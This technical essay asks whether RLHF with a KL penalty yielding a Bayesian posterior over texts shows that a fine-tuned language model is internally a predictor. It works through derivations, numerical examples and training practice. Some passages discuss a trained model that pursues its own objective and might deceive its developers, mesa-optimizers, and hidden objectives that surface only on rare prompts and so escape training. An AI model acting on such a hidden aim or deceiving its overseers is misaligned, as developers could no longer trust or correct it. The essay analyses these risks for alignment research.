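# Does matching a Bayesian posterior show what a fine-tuned language model computes inside?

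## What does it mean to say that preference training reaches a Bayesian posterior?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text until people prefer what it writes. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward the model for replies that people would rate highly and penalize it for drifting from the original model. This trade-off has exactly one best solution, given by a short formula that updates the original model's probabilities on the reward as if by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Statisticians call the probabilities before such an update the prior and those after it the posterior.

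The formula describes which texts the model produces and how often. Some AI safety researchers have used it to support the idea that, internally, the model is still a text predictor working under a condition after preference training, and has not become an agent with its own aims. That idea may be right, but it does not follow from the formula alone.

### Language models, reward models and the KL penalty

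A language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text x gives the probability of the whole text, `pi(x)`. The model is a neural network, which computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the weights in many small steps so that the network gives high probability to a very large body of human writing.

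A network trained this way imitates the bad along with the good. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, lists insults, leaked personal details, falsehoods and social bias among the results, and describes RLHF as the dominant remedy. It begins with annotators, who read two replies to the same conversation and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to turn any text into a single number, the reward `r(x)`, in such a way that the gap between two rewards predicts the annotators' choice:

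```
P(x1 preferred to x2) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(x1) - r(x2))))
```

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Finally, developers freeze the reward model and train the language model further (fine-tuning) so that it generates texts that score well.

Reward alone is a poor target for this last step. A model that maximized only expected reward would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration of all texts. They cite loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation as evidence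 that it happens. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but they reply that a full distribution makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality.

The usual protection against collapse is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

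```
KL(q, p) = average of [log q(x) - log p(x)] over texts x drawn from q
```

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The order of the two matters, since the average runs over texts drawn from the first. Writing `pi0` for the original model, the pretrained language model before preference training, and q for any candidate distribution over texts, the objective of KL-regularized training is

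```
J(q) = average of r(x) under q  -  beta * KL(q, pi0)
```

The positive number beta sets how much extra reward justifies one nat of departure from the original model. In practice, the penalty may measure departure from a network that has already had some fine-tuning on example replies. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes the reference as usually "a pretrained or (supervised) fine-tuned language model". The mathematics is the same, but the prior is then the fine-tuned network, including whatever the earlier fine-tuning changed. When the model answers a prompt, every quantity also depends on that prompt, and the argument below applies to each prompt separately.

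### Deriving the optimum

Define a new distribution, the target posterior, by multiplying each text's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

```
pi*(x) = pi0(x) * exp(r(x)/beta) / Z
Z = sum over all texts of pi0(x) * exp(r(x)/beta)
```

Dividing by the normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The claim is that only this distribution maximizes J.

Start by writing out the KL penalty inside the objective and taking the factor -beta outside:

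```
J(q) = -beta * average under q of [log q(x) - log pi0(x) - r(x)/beta]
```

Next, take the logarithm of the definition of the target posterior. This gives `log pi0(x) + r(x)/beta = log pi*(x) + log Z`. Substituting the right-hand side into the bracket yields

```
J(q) = -beta * average under q of [log q(x) - log pi*(x) - log Z]
     = -beta * KL(q, pi*) + beta * log Z
```

The last term does not depend on q, so raising the objective is equivalent to shrinking the KL divergence from the target posterior. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective reaches its maximum, `beta * log Z`, only when q is the target posterior.

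This is the central result of Korbak and colleagues. Their paper states the relation between the two quantities as a proportionality, omitting an additive constant; the theorem in Korbak's thesis includes both beta and log Z. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves the same result by setting the derivatives of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and derives uniqueness from the objective's curvature. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves it without calculus, using only the fact that KL divergence is non-negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

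The conditions are mild. Beta must be positive, and Z must be finite, which it is whenever rewards have an upper limit. Texts to which the original model gives zero probability stay at zero whatever their reward, because any factor times zero is zero.

The identity for J holds for every distribution q, including those a given network can produce. If the network cannot produce the target posterior, the best available model is the one with the smallest divergence `KL(q, pi*)` from that posterior. The proof involves only distributions, which are lists of texts with their probabilities, and not weights, layers or training steps.

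### A worked example

Suppose the original model can give only three replies to a question. It gives A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.7, 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They sum to 1.983, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the posterior. The table also shows the posterior for a much larger and a much smaller beta.

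| Reply | Prior | Reward | Posterior, beta = 10 | Posterior, beta = 1 | Posterior, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.671 | 0.353 | below 0.0001 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.212 | 0.274 | about 0.0001 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.373 | over 0.999 |

At beta = 1 the update is moderate. Reply C narrowly becomes the most likely, and the reply with no reward keeps more than a third of the probability. This middle course scores higher on the objective than either extreme. Leaving the original model unchanged scores 0.4, its average reward, with no penalty. Always giving reply C yields a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.303 nats, for a total of about -0.303. The posterior scores 0.684, which is the logarithm of 1.983, as the derivation requires.

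At beta = 0.1, departures from the original model are penalized only lightly, and reply C takes over 99.9% of the probability. A model that always gave reply C would now score practically the same as the posterior, about 1.77. The formula therefore covers everything from a light adjustment of the original model to nearly pure reward maximization, and the result is equally Bayesian in form throughout that range. Calling a trained model a posterior without giving beta doesn't specify how hard the training pushed towards reward.

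When beta is small, the prior does little to keep unlikely texts improbable in the posterior. If the original model gives one text a million times the probability of another, the less likely text needs a reward higher by 13.8 times beta to become equally probable. That difference is 138 at beta = 10 but only 1.38 at beta = 0.1, which is less than the difference in reward between reply C and reply A.

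### In what sense the update is Bayesian

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true), then scales the results to sum to 1. In the formula for the target posterior, the hypotheses are texts, the prior is the original model, and `exp(r(x)/beta)` takes the place of the likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues make this exact by introducing an imaginary yes-or-no event, "optimality", whose probability given a text x is `exp(r(x))`, with beta set to 1. A probability cannot exceed one, so they require rewards to be zero or negative. That is less of a restriction than it looks. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example gives -2, -1 and 0, the corresponding likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and Bayes' rule returns 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373 as before. The subtracted constant disappears into Z, just as it disappears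 from the reward model's predictions about annotators. (An upper limit on rewards is still necessary, or there would be no constant to subtract.)

Similarly, beta can naturally be read as the strength of the evidence. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises every likelihood to the tenth power, as observing the same evidence ten times independently would.

Ordinary conditioning is a special case. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The designer multiplies the original probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 otherwise (the paper mistakenly swaps these values), then normalizes. Clean texts keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the result is the original distribution conditioned on the absence of curses. A finite reward gives a softer version, in which unwanted texts become rarer but don't disappear. When AI safety researchers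 describe a trained model as "a conditional of the pretrained distribution", they have both versions in mind.

Nobody observes the evidence in question. The likelihood is defined from the reward, and Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard choice among several. "Bayesian" here describes the form of the solution and does not require anything in the trained network to weigh evidence.

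The history of the formula supports a cautious reading. Dymetman traces the same exponential form through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory, where Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) derived it for systems that are penalized for steering. It reappeared in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning before language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak notes that a 2019 RLHF paper by Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimum without deriving it. Korbak and colleagues place their own derivation within "control as inference", a framework that treats the decisions of an agent with preferences and an environment as probabilistic inference. The formula described the ideal behaviour of decision-makers before anyone applied it to text predictors, so matching it does not by itself show which of the two a model is.

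Korbak and colleagues argue that the inference reading explains more than the reward reading. They point out that reward maximization without a divergence term leads to collapse, while methods that minimize divergence from a target distribution work well even when they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. One such method, Generative Distributional Control, obtains comparable results. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it matches a distribution. This is a good argument about which part of the objective makes the training work, but it doesn't address what the resulting network computes inside. They also acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

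### Modelling and inference

Korbak and colleagues use their result to separate two tasks, modelling and inference. Modelling means deciding which distribution over texts would be desirable, and inference means producing samples from that distribution or something close to it. The terms come from probabilistic programming, in which a programmer first writes down a model and then applies a general method to answer questions about it.

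Modelling, which includes choosing the prior, reward and beta, can go wrong before fine-tuning starts. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a language model optimized against it can exploit its errors. People also disagree with one another. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time; agreement between annotators and researchers was 77% in one project and 63% in another. A network that matched the target posterior perfectly would reproduce all these flaws in the reward.

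Training can fail to reach the target posterior for separate reasons. The posterior is defined once the original model, the reward and beta are fixed, even if no network represents it. Korbak and colleagues call it "non-parametric" and point out that it may lie outside the class of distributions that a language model with adjustable weights can represent. A given transformer, the design behind current language models, may therefore have no setting of its weights that yields the target exactly. Fan raises a related concern that the training methods in use optimize stand-ins for the objective and may not reach its optimum.

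The two broad families of inference methods differ in whether they change the model's weights, which matters for what happens inside the model. Variational inference adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution as close as possible to the target in KL divergence, and KL-regularized training is one example. Sampling methods leave the original model as it is and change how text is generated from it. In the simplest, called filtering or rejection sampling, replies are generated and discarded until one passes a check.

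Filtering can reproduce the three-reply example exactly. We draw replies from the original model and keep each one with probability `exp((r(x) - 2)/beta)`. At beta = 1, we keep reply A 13.5% of the time, B 36.8% of the time and C every time. We keep about 27% of all draws, and among these, A, B and C occur with probabilities 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373.

The filter generates candidates, evaluates each one and uses the evaluations to select the output, and it repeats this every time a user asks the question. A fine-tuned network that produces the same three probabilities directly needs no search at run time, because most of the computation was done during training and stored in the weights. This is called amortized computation. An observer who saw only the replies could not tell the two systems apart. The comparison shows that very different procedures can produce the same posterior. It does not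 show that trained networks contain anything like the filter, because the filter's generating and evaluating happen in a program outside the network.

### Posteriors over outputs, hidden variables and weights

Part of the confusion about Bayesian accounts of language models comes from the word "posterior", which researchers apply to distributions over quite different things.

The posterior in Korbak and colleagues' theorem is a probability distribution over the texts a model can output. In principle, anyone can check whether a model matches it without looking inside the model, by comparing how often the model writes each text with `pi0(x) * exp(r(x)/beta) / Z`.

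A posterior over the hidden variables of a task assigns probabilities to possible explanations of the text so far. Fan sets out the standard case, in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A task f, drawn at random from a prior P(f), produces the examples. The posterior probability of f is proportional to P(f) times the probability of each example under f. The best prediction for the next case averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by that posterior.

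Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, one that produces the answer "yes" 90% of the time and one that produces it 50% of the time. After a single "yes", the probability of the 90% task is 0.643, and averaging over the two tasks gives a probability of 0.757 that the next answer is also "yes". A network could output 0.757 without representing 0.643, the probability of the hidden task, anywhere inside it, for instance by having memorized which prediction goes with which sequence of answers. Fan interprets the transformer as approximating the averaged prediction directly, but acknowledges a body of work that interprets the network as performing something like a step of gradient descent on the examples as it processes them.

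A posterior over network weights is a probability distribution over whole networks that might have produced the training data, obtained by applying Bayes' rule to a prior over weight settings. Preference training normally produces a single network with one setting of the weights, rather than a distribution over networks. In Korbak and colleagues' account, training adjusts the weights to approximate a distribution over texts, and the uncertainty is not about the weights themselves. The theorem therefore has no bearing on which of the many networks with similar outputs gradient descent is likely to find.

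A result about one of these posteriors does not carry over to the others without further argument. A model can match the posterior over outputs without internally estimating any hidden variable, and the match cannot be used to rank weight settings that achieve it equally well.

### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose treating a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world. They picture the model as having hidden states that represent aspects of the world, along with an account of how the world produces internet text and how that text enters a training set. In this picture, the model treats a prompt as an observation, infers which states of the world would most likely have produced it, and then predicts the text that would come next. As an example of the inference step, they say that if you learn someone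 will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you should infer that it was already there yesterday.

Prompting is one way to condition a pretrained model, and preference training may be another. *Conditioning Predictive Models* defines the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" as the claim that such training produces a predictive model that implements a conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than some sort of agent. The paper describes this hypothesis as "plausible, but uncertain".

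If the trained model is a predictor, developers can work out which condition would be safe and choose a reward that brings it about. If it is an agent that optimizes for reward, or for something else that happened to earn reward in training, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop it from pursuing its objective, possibly by deceiving its developers.

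In *Interactions with other approaches*, a later part of the same work, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, then RLHF with a KL penalty would be an effective way of ensuring that the conditioning hypothesis holds. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which proves that one distribution over texts maximizes the objective. The theorem doesn't establish whether real training gets near that distribution, which is an empirical question. Even if a model matched the target posterior exactly, that would show only which texts it writes and how often. The conditioning hypothesis also makes a claim about mechanism, meaning the computation that the trained weights carry out to get from input to output.

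If a system "implements" the conditional whenever its outputs follow the conditioned distribution, a perfect match would settle the matter, but the hypothesis would no longer distinguish a predictor from an agent that wrote text with the same probabilities, which is the reason for stating it. Hubinger and colleagues evidently intend a stronger reading, since they describe the hypothesis as being about how the model generalizes, not how much reward it gets. Generalization includes behaviour on inputs unlike those in training, where the mechanism matters. Inferring the mechanism from the outputs requires an additional premise, for example that only a predictor could produce such outputs, or that gradient descent from a predictive starting point tends to keep the network predictive, and the theorem establishes neither of these.

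If the original model's distribution is a mixture over possible situations in the world, then reweighting texts by `exp(r(x)/beta)` also reweights the situations, so those that tend to produce high-reward texts gain probability. An analyst can always compute this implied posterior over situations from the mixture and the reweighting. But the posterior is a property of the distribution, and it does not show that the network represents situations or updates its estimates of them.

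When a reader of the online edition objected that the picture of hidden states and backward inference seemed extremely strong, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues replied, "I don't expect the model to in fact implement anything like a Bayes net" (a set of variables with explicit probabilistic links between them). They likewise described backward inference as a conceptual aid for thinking about how a predictor might work, not as a literal description. This sensible concession narrows the hypothesis to a contrast between predictor and agent, without a commitment to any particular machinery inside the predictor.

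Even if the hypothesis were true, there would be a second uncertainty about what the model had been conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a reward for helpfulness could lead to a model conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI", on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or on the bare statement that the text is helpful. All three are consistent with good performance in training. They suggest rewards with a clearer probabilistic meaning, such as the logarithm of a human estimate of the probability that a reply has some definite property. That would make the intended update easier to interpret, but it would not determine which description the network had learned.

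### What there is to look for inside a network

Evidence about a network's mechanism comes largely from its activations, the intermediate numbers each layer produces while the network runs.

Internal search is a computation inside the network that generates or represents several options, evaluates them and uses the result to choose the output. The filter described above would count as internal search if the drawing, scoring and discarding all happened within the network's own activations. Goal-directed circuitry consists of internal parts that represent an outcome and, across varied inputs, select outputs because they lead to that outcome. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process with its own objective, so it combines search with a goal.

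Search and goals can also occur separately. A network that has to continue the record of a chess game may do best by searching through possible moves, even if it has no goal of making either player win. A network might also steer reliably towards an outcome by following learned rules, without ever comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues allow for search without goals, since they think even a model whose predictions are exactly right might search internally over algorithms to solve some problem. They worry that this search could find an algorithm with harmful aims. Finding search inside a preference-trained model would therefore not refute the conditioning hypothesis. Goal-directed circuitry that controls the model's choice of output would be much harder to reconcile with it, but investigators would have to distinguish the model's own goals from those of a person or character whose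 text it is predicting.

Researchers in this area often use two kinds of test, probes and causal interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. If a probe can recover, say, the reward that a half-written reply will eventually receive, that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change the activations while the network is running and see whether the output changes. If altering the stored estimate of reward changes the continuation, the estimate helps determine what the network writes.

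## How closely does real training match that posterior, and on which inputs?

The theorem gives the distribution that scores best on the KL-regularized objective. To conclude that a particular trained model has this distribution, we must also assume that the network can represent it, training converges on it, the model samples enough different replies during training, and the training code includes the KL penalty in the right form. In practice, each assumption fails to some degree.

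Much of the recent evidence comes from training models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The target posterior multiplies the weight of every correct reply by the same factor, `exp(1/beta)`, so the odds of a correct reply rise by that factor, while correct replies keep their probabilities relative to one another. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that for the posterior to be right 90% of the time, beta must be 0.23 if the original model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. As beta approaches zero, the posterior approaches the original model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

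Developers often use much smaller values of beta. *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats 0.04 as a large coefficient, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 on one set of mathematics problems. Taken at face value, a beta of 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct reply by about 72 billion. The target posterior is then practically the same as the filtered model on any question that the original model has a realistic chance of answering correctly.

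### Representation, optimization and exploration

Dymetman cites proofs that for some ordinary language models and simple checking programs, no model of the same general type can match the filtered model exactly. The training objective then favors the available model q with the smallest `KL(q, pi*)`. When beta is small, this divergence penalizes q far more for giving wrong answers than for leaving out right ones.

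Suppose the original model is right half the time and beta is 0.04. A model that always gives the same correct reply, one with a posterior probability of 1%, is 4.6 nats from the posterior. A model that keeps the original's full variety of correct replies but is wrong a quarter of the time is 5.7 nats away. Of these two models, the one that repeats itself would score better on the objective.

Dymetman demonstrates the effect in an example small enough to calculate exactly. Each text is three symbols long, drawn from an alphabet of three, and is correct if its last symbol matches its first. The original model is correct about 35% of the time. The model being trained chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the rule. As beta falls, its accuracy rises to almost 100%, but its outputs lose their variety. At beta = 0.2, three of the nine correct texts hold 97%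 of the probability, and at beta = 0.1 a single text does. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the trained model ends up about 0.67 from the filtered model, although a model with the same restriction could have come within about 0.37.

Transformers can use all the preceding text, so they face no restriction this severe, and Dymetman describes the collapse as a qualitative prediction for real models. But the collapse does not depend entirely on the restriction. When Dymetman let the model use both earlier symbols, so that it could represent the filtered model, gradient training from the original model still collapsed at small beta. So even if a network can represent the posterior, training may not reach it.

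Exploration fails because the model learns only from replies it produces. Suppose the original model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts. At beta = 0.04, the target posterior puts 98.6% of its probability on correct replies. A training run that draws 10,000 replies to this problem has about one chance in 100,000 of producing a correct one. If it produces none, every reply earns zero, and the rewards for this problem can't guide the model towards a solution. The model may still learn to solve the problem by training on easier ones, but that depends on how the network generalizes, which the theorem does not cover. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, saying that KL regularization makes training more stable but allows little exploration beyond what the original model was already likely to produce.

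### What the penalty in the code optimizes

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over all possible texts, so developers estimate it from sampled replies. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compare two estimates in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The simple one is `log q(x) - log pi0(x)` for a sampled reply x. The other adds `pi0(x)/q(x) - 1`, which makes the estimate less noisy. The added term averages to zero, so both estimates equal the true divergence on average.

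Training also needs the gradient, which is how the divergence changes as the weights change. The weights affect both the estimate for a given reply and which replies the model produces. If developers add the estimate to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), standard software accounts only for the first effect. For the simple estimate, that effect averages to zero, so the KL penalty does nothing on average. Subtracting the simple estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient. Of the four combinations of estimate and placement, only this one did so, and it no longer does when the replies come from an older version of the model.

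Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. Putting the simple estimate in the loss made training unstable, and putting the less noisy estimate in the reward made it collapse. The other two combinations were stable, and the one with the correct gradient gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material.

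The less noisy estimate in the loss is the version popularized by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that scores each reply against others to the same prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when the replies come from the current model, the gradient of this penalty is that of the KL divergence taken in the other order, `KL(pi0, q)`. This changes the optimum. Maximizing average reward minus `beta * KL(pi0, q)` gives

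```
q(x) = beta * pi0(x) / (c - r(x))
```

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. For replies A, B and C in the earlier worked example, at beta = 1, the new formula gives 0.319, 0.167 and 0.514, whereas the target posterior gives 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373. The result still reweights the original model by reward, but it is a different distribution from the one in the theorem. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of replies, so its true optimum differs again.

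### Reasoning training without a penalty

Some developers leave out the penalty. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers, by Liu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that recommend this on the grounds that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Experiments partly support this view. In *PrAg-PO*, a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy when the original model is reasonably capable, and that it can hinder learning when the original model is weak.

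It is unclear how common it has become to omit the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most practical methods include KL regularization, and Shah and colleagues call it ubiquitous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers also use the penalty when training reasoning models, and *Logic-RL* (2025) is one example. These passing descriptions and one example are not a survey, but they give good reason to doubt that the penalty has disappeared from reasoning training.

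When developers omit the KL penalty, beta is zero and the objective no longer has a unique optimum. If every correct reply earns a reward of 1, any distribution that produces only correct replies scores 1. A model that always repeats one correct answer therefore scores the same as the original model filtered to correct replies. The original model still influences the outcome, because training starts from its weights and initially uses its replies, but the objective does not determine which correct replies the trained model gives.

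The most visible departure from the posterior is a loss of diversity. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR made a single reply more likely to be correct but made it less likely that at least one of many replies would be, sometimes less likely than with the original model. The exact posterior could not have this effect, because it raises the chance of a correct reply on every question the original model can sometimes answer. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also say that such collapse should not occur in the limit derived by Korbak and colleagues, and they suggest that there may be other, more troubling differences. A stronger penalty may not prevent the collapse. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising beta sharply reduced `KL(q, pi0)`, but `KL(pi0, q)`, which is large when the trained model has nearly stopped writing texts that the original often wrote, fell much more slowly. *ARMOR* attributes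 this to the loss of useful lines of reasoning. The gap between the two divergences is weaker evidence of such a loss than it seems, because the exact posterior has a gap too. If half of the original model's replies are correct and beta is 0.04, the posterior's divergences are 0.69 and 11.8 nats respectively, because it almost eliminates incorrect replies.

### Can other constraints replace the penalty?

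Training without an explicit penalty can still keep the model close to the original. Developers can stop once the model has moved a chosen distance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method in RLHF, also restrains each update so that the model stays close to the version that produced the current batch of replies. In a discussion of the result of Korbak and colleagues, the researcher Jacob Hilton remarked that when training changes the model only a little, developers with a well-tuned PPO could remove the penalty from the reward and let this constraint on each update control the rate of change.

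The formula for the posterior gives this view some support. Suppose each step finds the exact optimum of average reward minus eta times the KL divergence from the previous version of the model. Each step then multiplies every text's probability by `exp(r(x)/eta)` and rescales, and after k steps the result is

```
q_k(x) = pi0(x) * exp(k * r(x)/eta) / Z_k
```

This is the target posterior with beta equal to eta/k. A hundred such steps with eta at 100 give the same distribution as one optimization with beta at 1, even though only the first step refers to the original model. Under these ideal conditions, stopping early amounts to choosing beta.

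Real updates don't solve each step exactly, and PPO's constraint has a different form. Without a stopping rule, the effective beta also falls towards zero as training continues. If each update raises the odds of some reply by 5%, a thousand updates raise them by a factor of more than 10^21. *Target Policy Optimization* illustrates how a step-wise penalty can stabilize learning without tying the model to a prior. Its small experiments trained models from scratch, so there was no pretrained model to preserve, and a penalty held each model near the version that had generated the current replies. Removing this penalty made GRPO's error increase during training when rewards were sparse.

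Hubinger and colleagues do not believe the formal result holds under early stopping or PPO's step-wise constraint, but they suspect the practical difference is small. They cite a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. At the same KL distance from the original model, training with an explicit penalty gave higher scores on the reward model used in training, but did not improve the true reward which that model was meant to approximate. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, and note that the difference in scores means training with and without the penalty produced different models. This is a reason not to rely on the experiment here, because two models can earn the same true reward at the same KL distance and still assign very different probabilities to particular texts.

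### An average over training prompts

A model can score almost perfectly on the objective and still be far from the posterior on some prompts. Shah and colleagues write the objective as an average over the training prompts, so a model falls short of the maximum by beta times the average of `KL(q, pi*)` over those prompts, with common prompts counting more than rare ones.

Suppose a prompt makes up one in a million of those used in training, and the model is 10 nats from the posterior on it. This would happen if, for example, the model always gave a reply to which the posterior assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The departure adds 0.00001 nats to the average. At beta = 0.04, it lowers the training objective by 0.0000004 units of reward, which the ordinary randomness of sampling would easily hide. If the developers draw 100,000 prompts for training, there is a 90% chance that this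 one never appears and so has no effect on training.

A small average KL divergence limits how common large departures from the posterior can be. KL divergence is never negative, so an average of 0.01 nats means that at most one prompt in a thousand can be 10 nats or more from the posterior. This bound is useful for predicting everyday behaviour if users' prompts resemble those in training, but it gives little protection against hidden objectives that show only on rare inputs.

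An investigator can check individual prompts without knowing the normalizing constant Z. For any two replies x1 and x2 to the same prompt, a model at the posterior must satisfy

```
log[q(x1)/q(x2)] = log[pi0(x1)/pi0(x2)] + (r(x1) - r(x2))/beta
```

Every number in this equation comes from the two language models and the reward model. A mismatch proves that the fine-tuned model departs from the posterior on that prompt, but agreement covers only the replies that the investigator tried.

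### Models that act where chance plays a part

In the cases discussed so far, the model writes all the text that earns the reward. A model that searches the web, runs programs or negotiates with a person writes only part of the transcript, and its environment supplies the rest. If the environment's responses involve chance, conditioning whole transcripts on reward gives a different result from KL-regularized training. Levine (2018) explains why in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on treating decisions as inference.

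Suppose the original model chooses equally often between two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The gamble pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 0.6 on average. With beta at 1, conditioning multiplies the probability of each possible transcript by the exponential of its reward:

```
safe:             0.5 * exp(1)       = 1.359
gamble and win:   0.5 * 0.2 * exp(3) = 2.009
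gamble and lose:  0.5 * 0.8 * exp(0) = 0.400
```

The two gambling transcripts make up about 64% of the total. Within them, wins outnumber losses five to one, although a real gamble wins only one time in five. Conditioning has changed the probability of winning as well as the probability that the model gambles. According to Levine, the inference favours risky actions because it proceeds as if the agent had some control over the environment.

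The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the model's choices change. Each action's weight is then multiplied by the exponential of its average reward, `exp(1)` for the safe action and `exp(0.6)` for the gamble, so the safe action gets about 60% of the probability. KL-regularized training has this optimum because the model collects its rewards in the real environment and cannot change that environment's probabilities. Levine shows that this is still a form of variational inference, in which the approximating distribution must leave the environment unchanged.

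| | Original model | Whole transcripts conditioned on reward | KL-regularized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe action | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the gamble | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Assumed chance that the gamble wins | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Average reward in the real environment | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

A model that copied the choices in the conditioned transcripts would get a lower average reward than the original model, 0.74 instead of 0.80. This is consistent with *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which studies models trained to imitate their own successful episodes and proves that exact conditioning on success cannot lower the success rate. In the example, "success" is an imaginary event with probability `exp(r - 3)`, the same device that Korbak and colleagues use to turn rewards into likelihoods. Copying the conditioned choices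 raises the probability of that event from 0.188 to 0.202.

Russo also notes that conditioning on success selects for "lucky draws" as well as good actions, and that a model imitating the actions cannot re-create the luck. This problem applies to models whose actions have uncertain consequences. It does not arise in ordinary text generation, where choosing a token just adds it to the text, so the earlier result for complete replies still holds.

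Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, apply the fixed-environment version to text-based games. They use a language model as the prior over actions and derive an objective that rewards success and penalizes divergence from that prior at each step. One of their methods leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates several candidate actions, a separate network estimates the future reward of each, and the program samples one, giving higher probability to those with higher estimates. As the number of candidates grows, the distribution of chosen actions approaches the optimum of the KL-regularized objective for those estimates.

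When a model acts under uncertainty, the optimum of KL-regularized training is an update of the model's own choices according to their average consequences in an environment it cannot change. This is also a standard description of rational choice under risk. It differs from conditioning the original distribution over whole transcripts on high reward, so the conditioning hypothesis must be stated more carefully for such models.

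## What must a network work out to write from the posterior one token at a time?

The target posterior assigns a probability to each complete text, but a language model has to choose its first token before the rest of the text exists and cannot change it later. To match the posterior, the model must give each token a probability that accounts for every way the text could continue. Even the first token's probability therefore depends on the rewards of complete texts that the model hasn't written yet.

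### The next-token rule

Take a partial text s and let the original model finish it in every way it might. The soft value of s summarizes the rewards of those finished texts:

```
V(s) = beta * log(average of exp(r(x)/beta) over the original model's continuations of s)
```

A finished text has no continuations left to average over, so its soft value equals its reward. For the empty text, the average covers everything the original model could write, and the soft value equals `beta * log Z`.

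To find the posterior probability that a text begins with s, we add up `pi0(x) * exp(r(x)/beta) / Z` over all texts that begin that way. The original probability of each is `pi0(s)` times the probability of its continuation, so the sum is

```
pi*(s) = pi0(s) * exp(V(s)/beta) / Z
```

Dividing the posterior probability of s followed by token a by the posterior probability of s alone gives the probability of a as the next token. Z cancels:

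```
pi*(a | s) = pi0(a | s) * exp((V(s followed by a) - V(s))/beta)
```

If we multiply these probabilities along a whole text, the intermediate soft values cancel too, leaving the formula for the target posterior. A model that follows the rule at every token therefore has exactly the target posterior as its distribution over whole texts.

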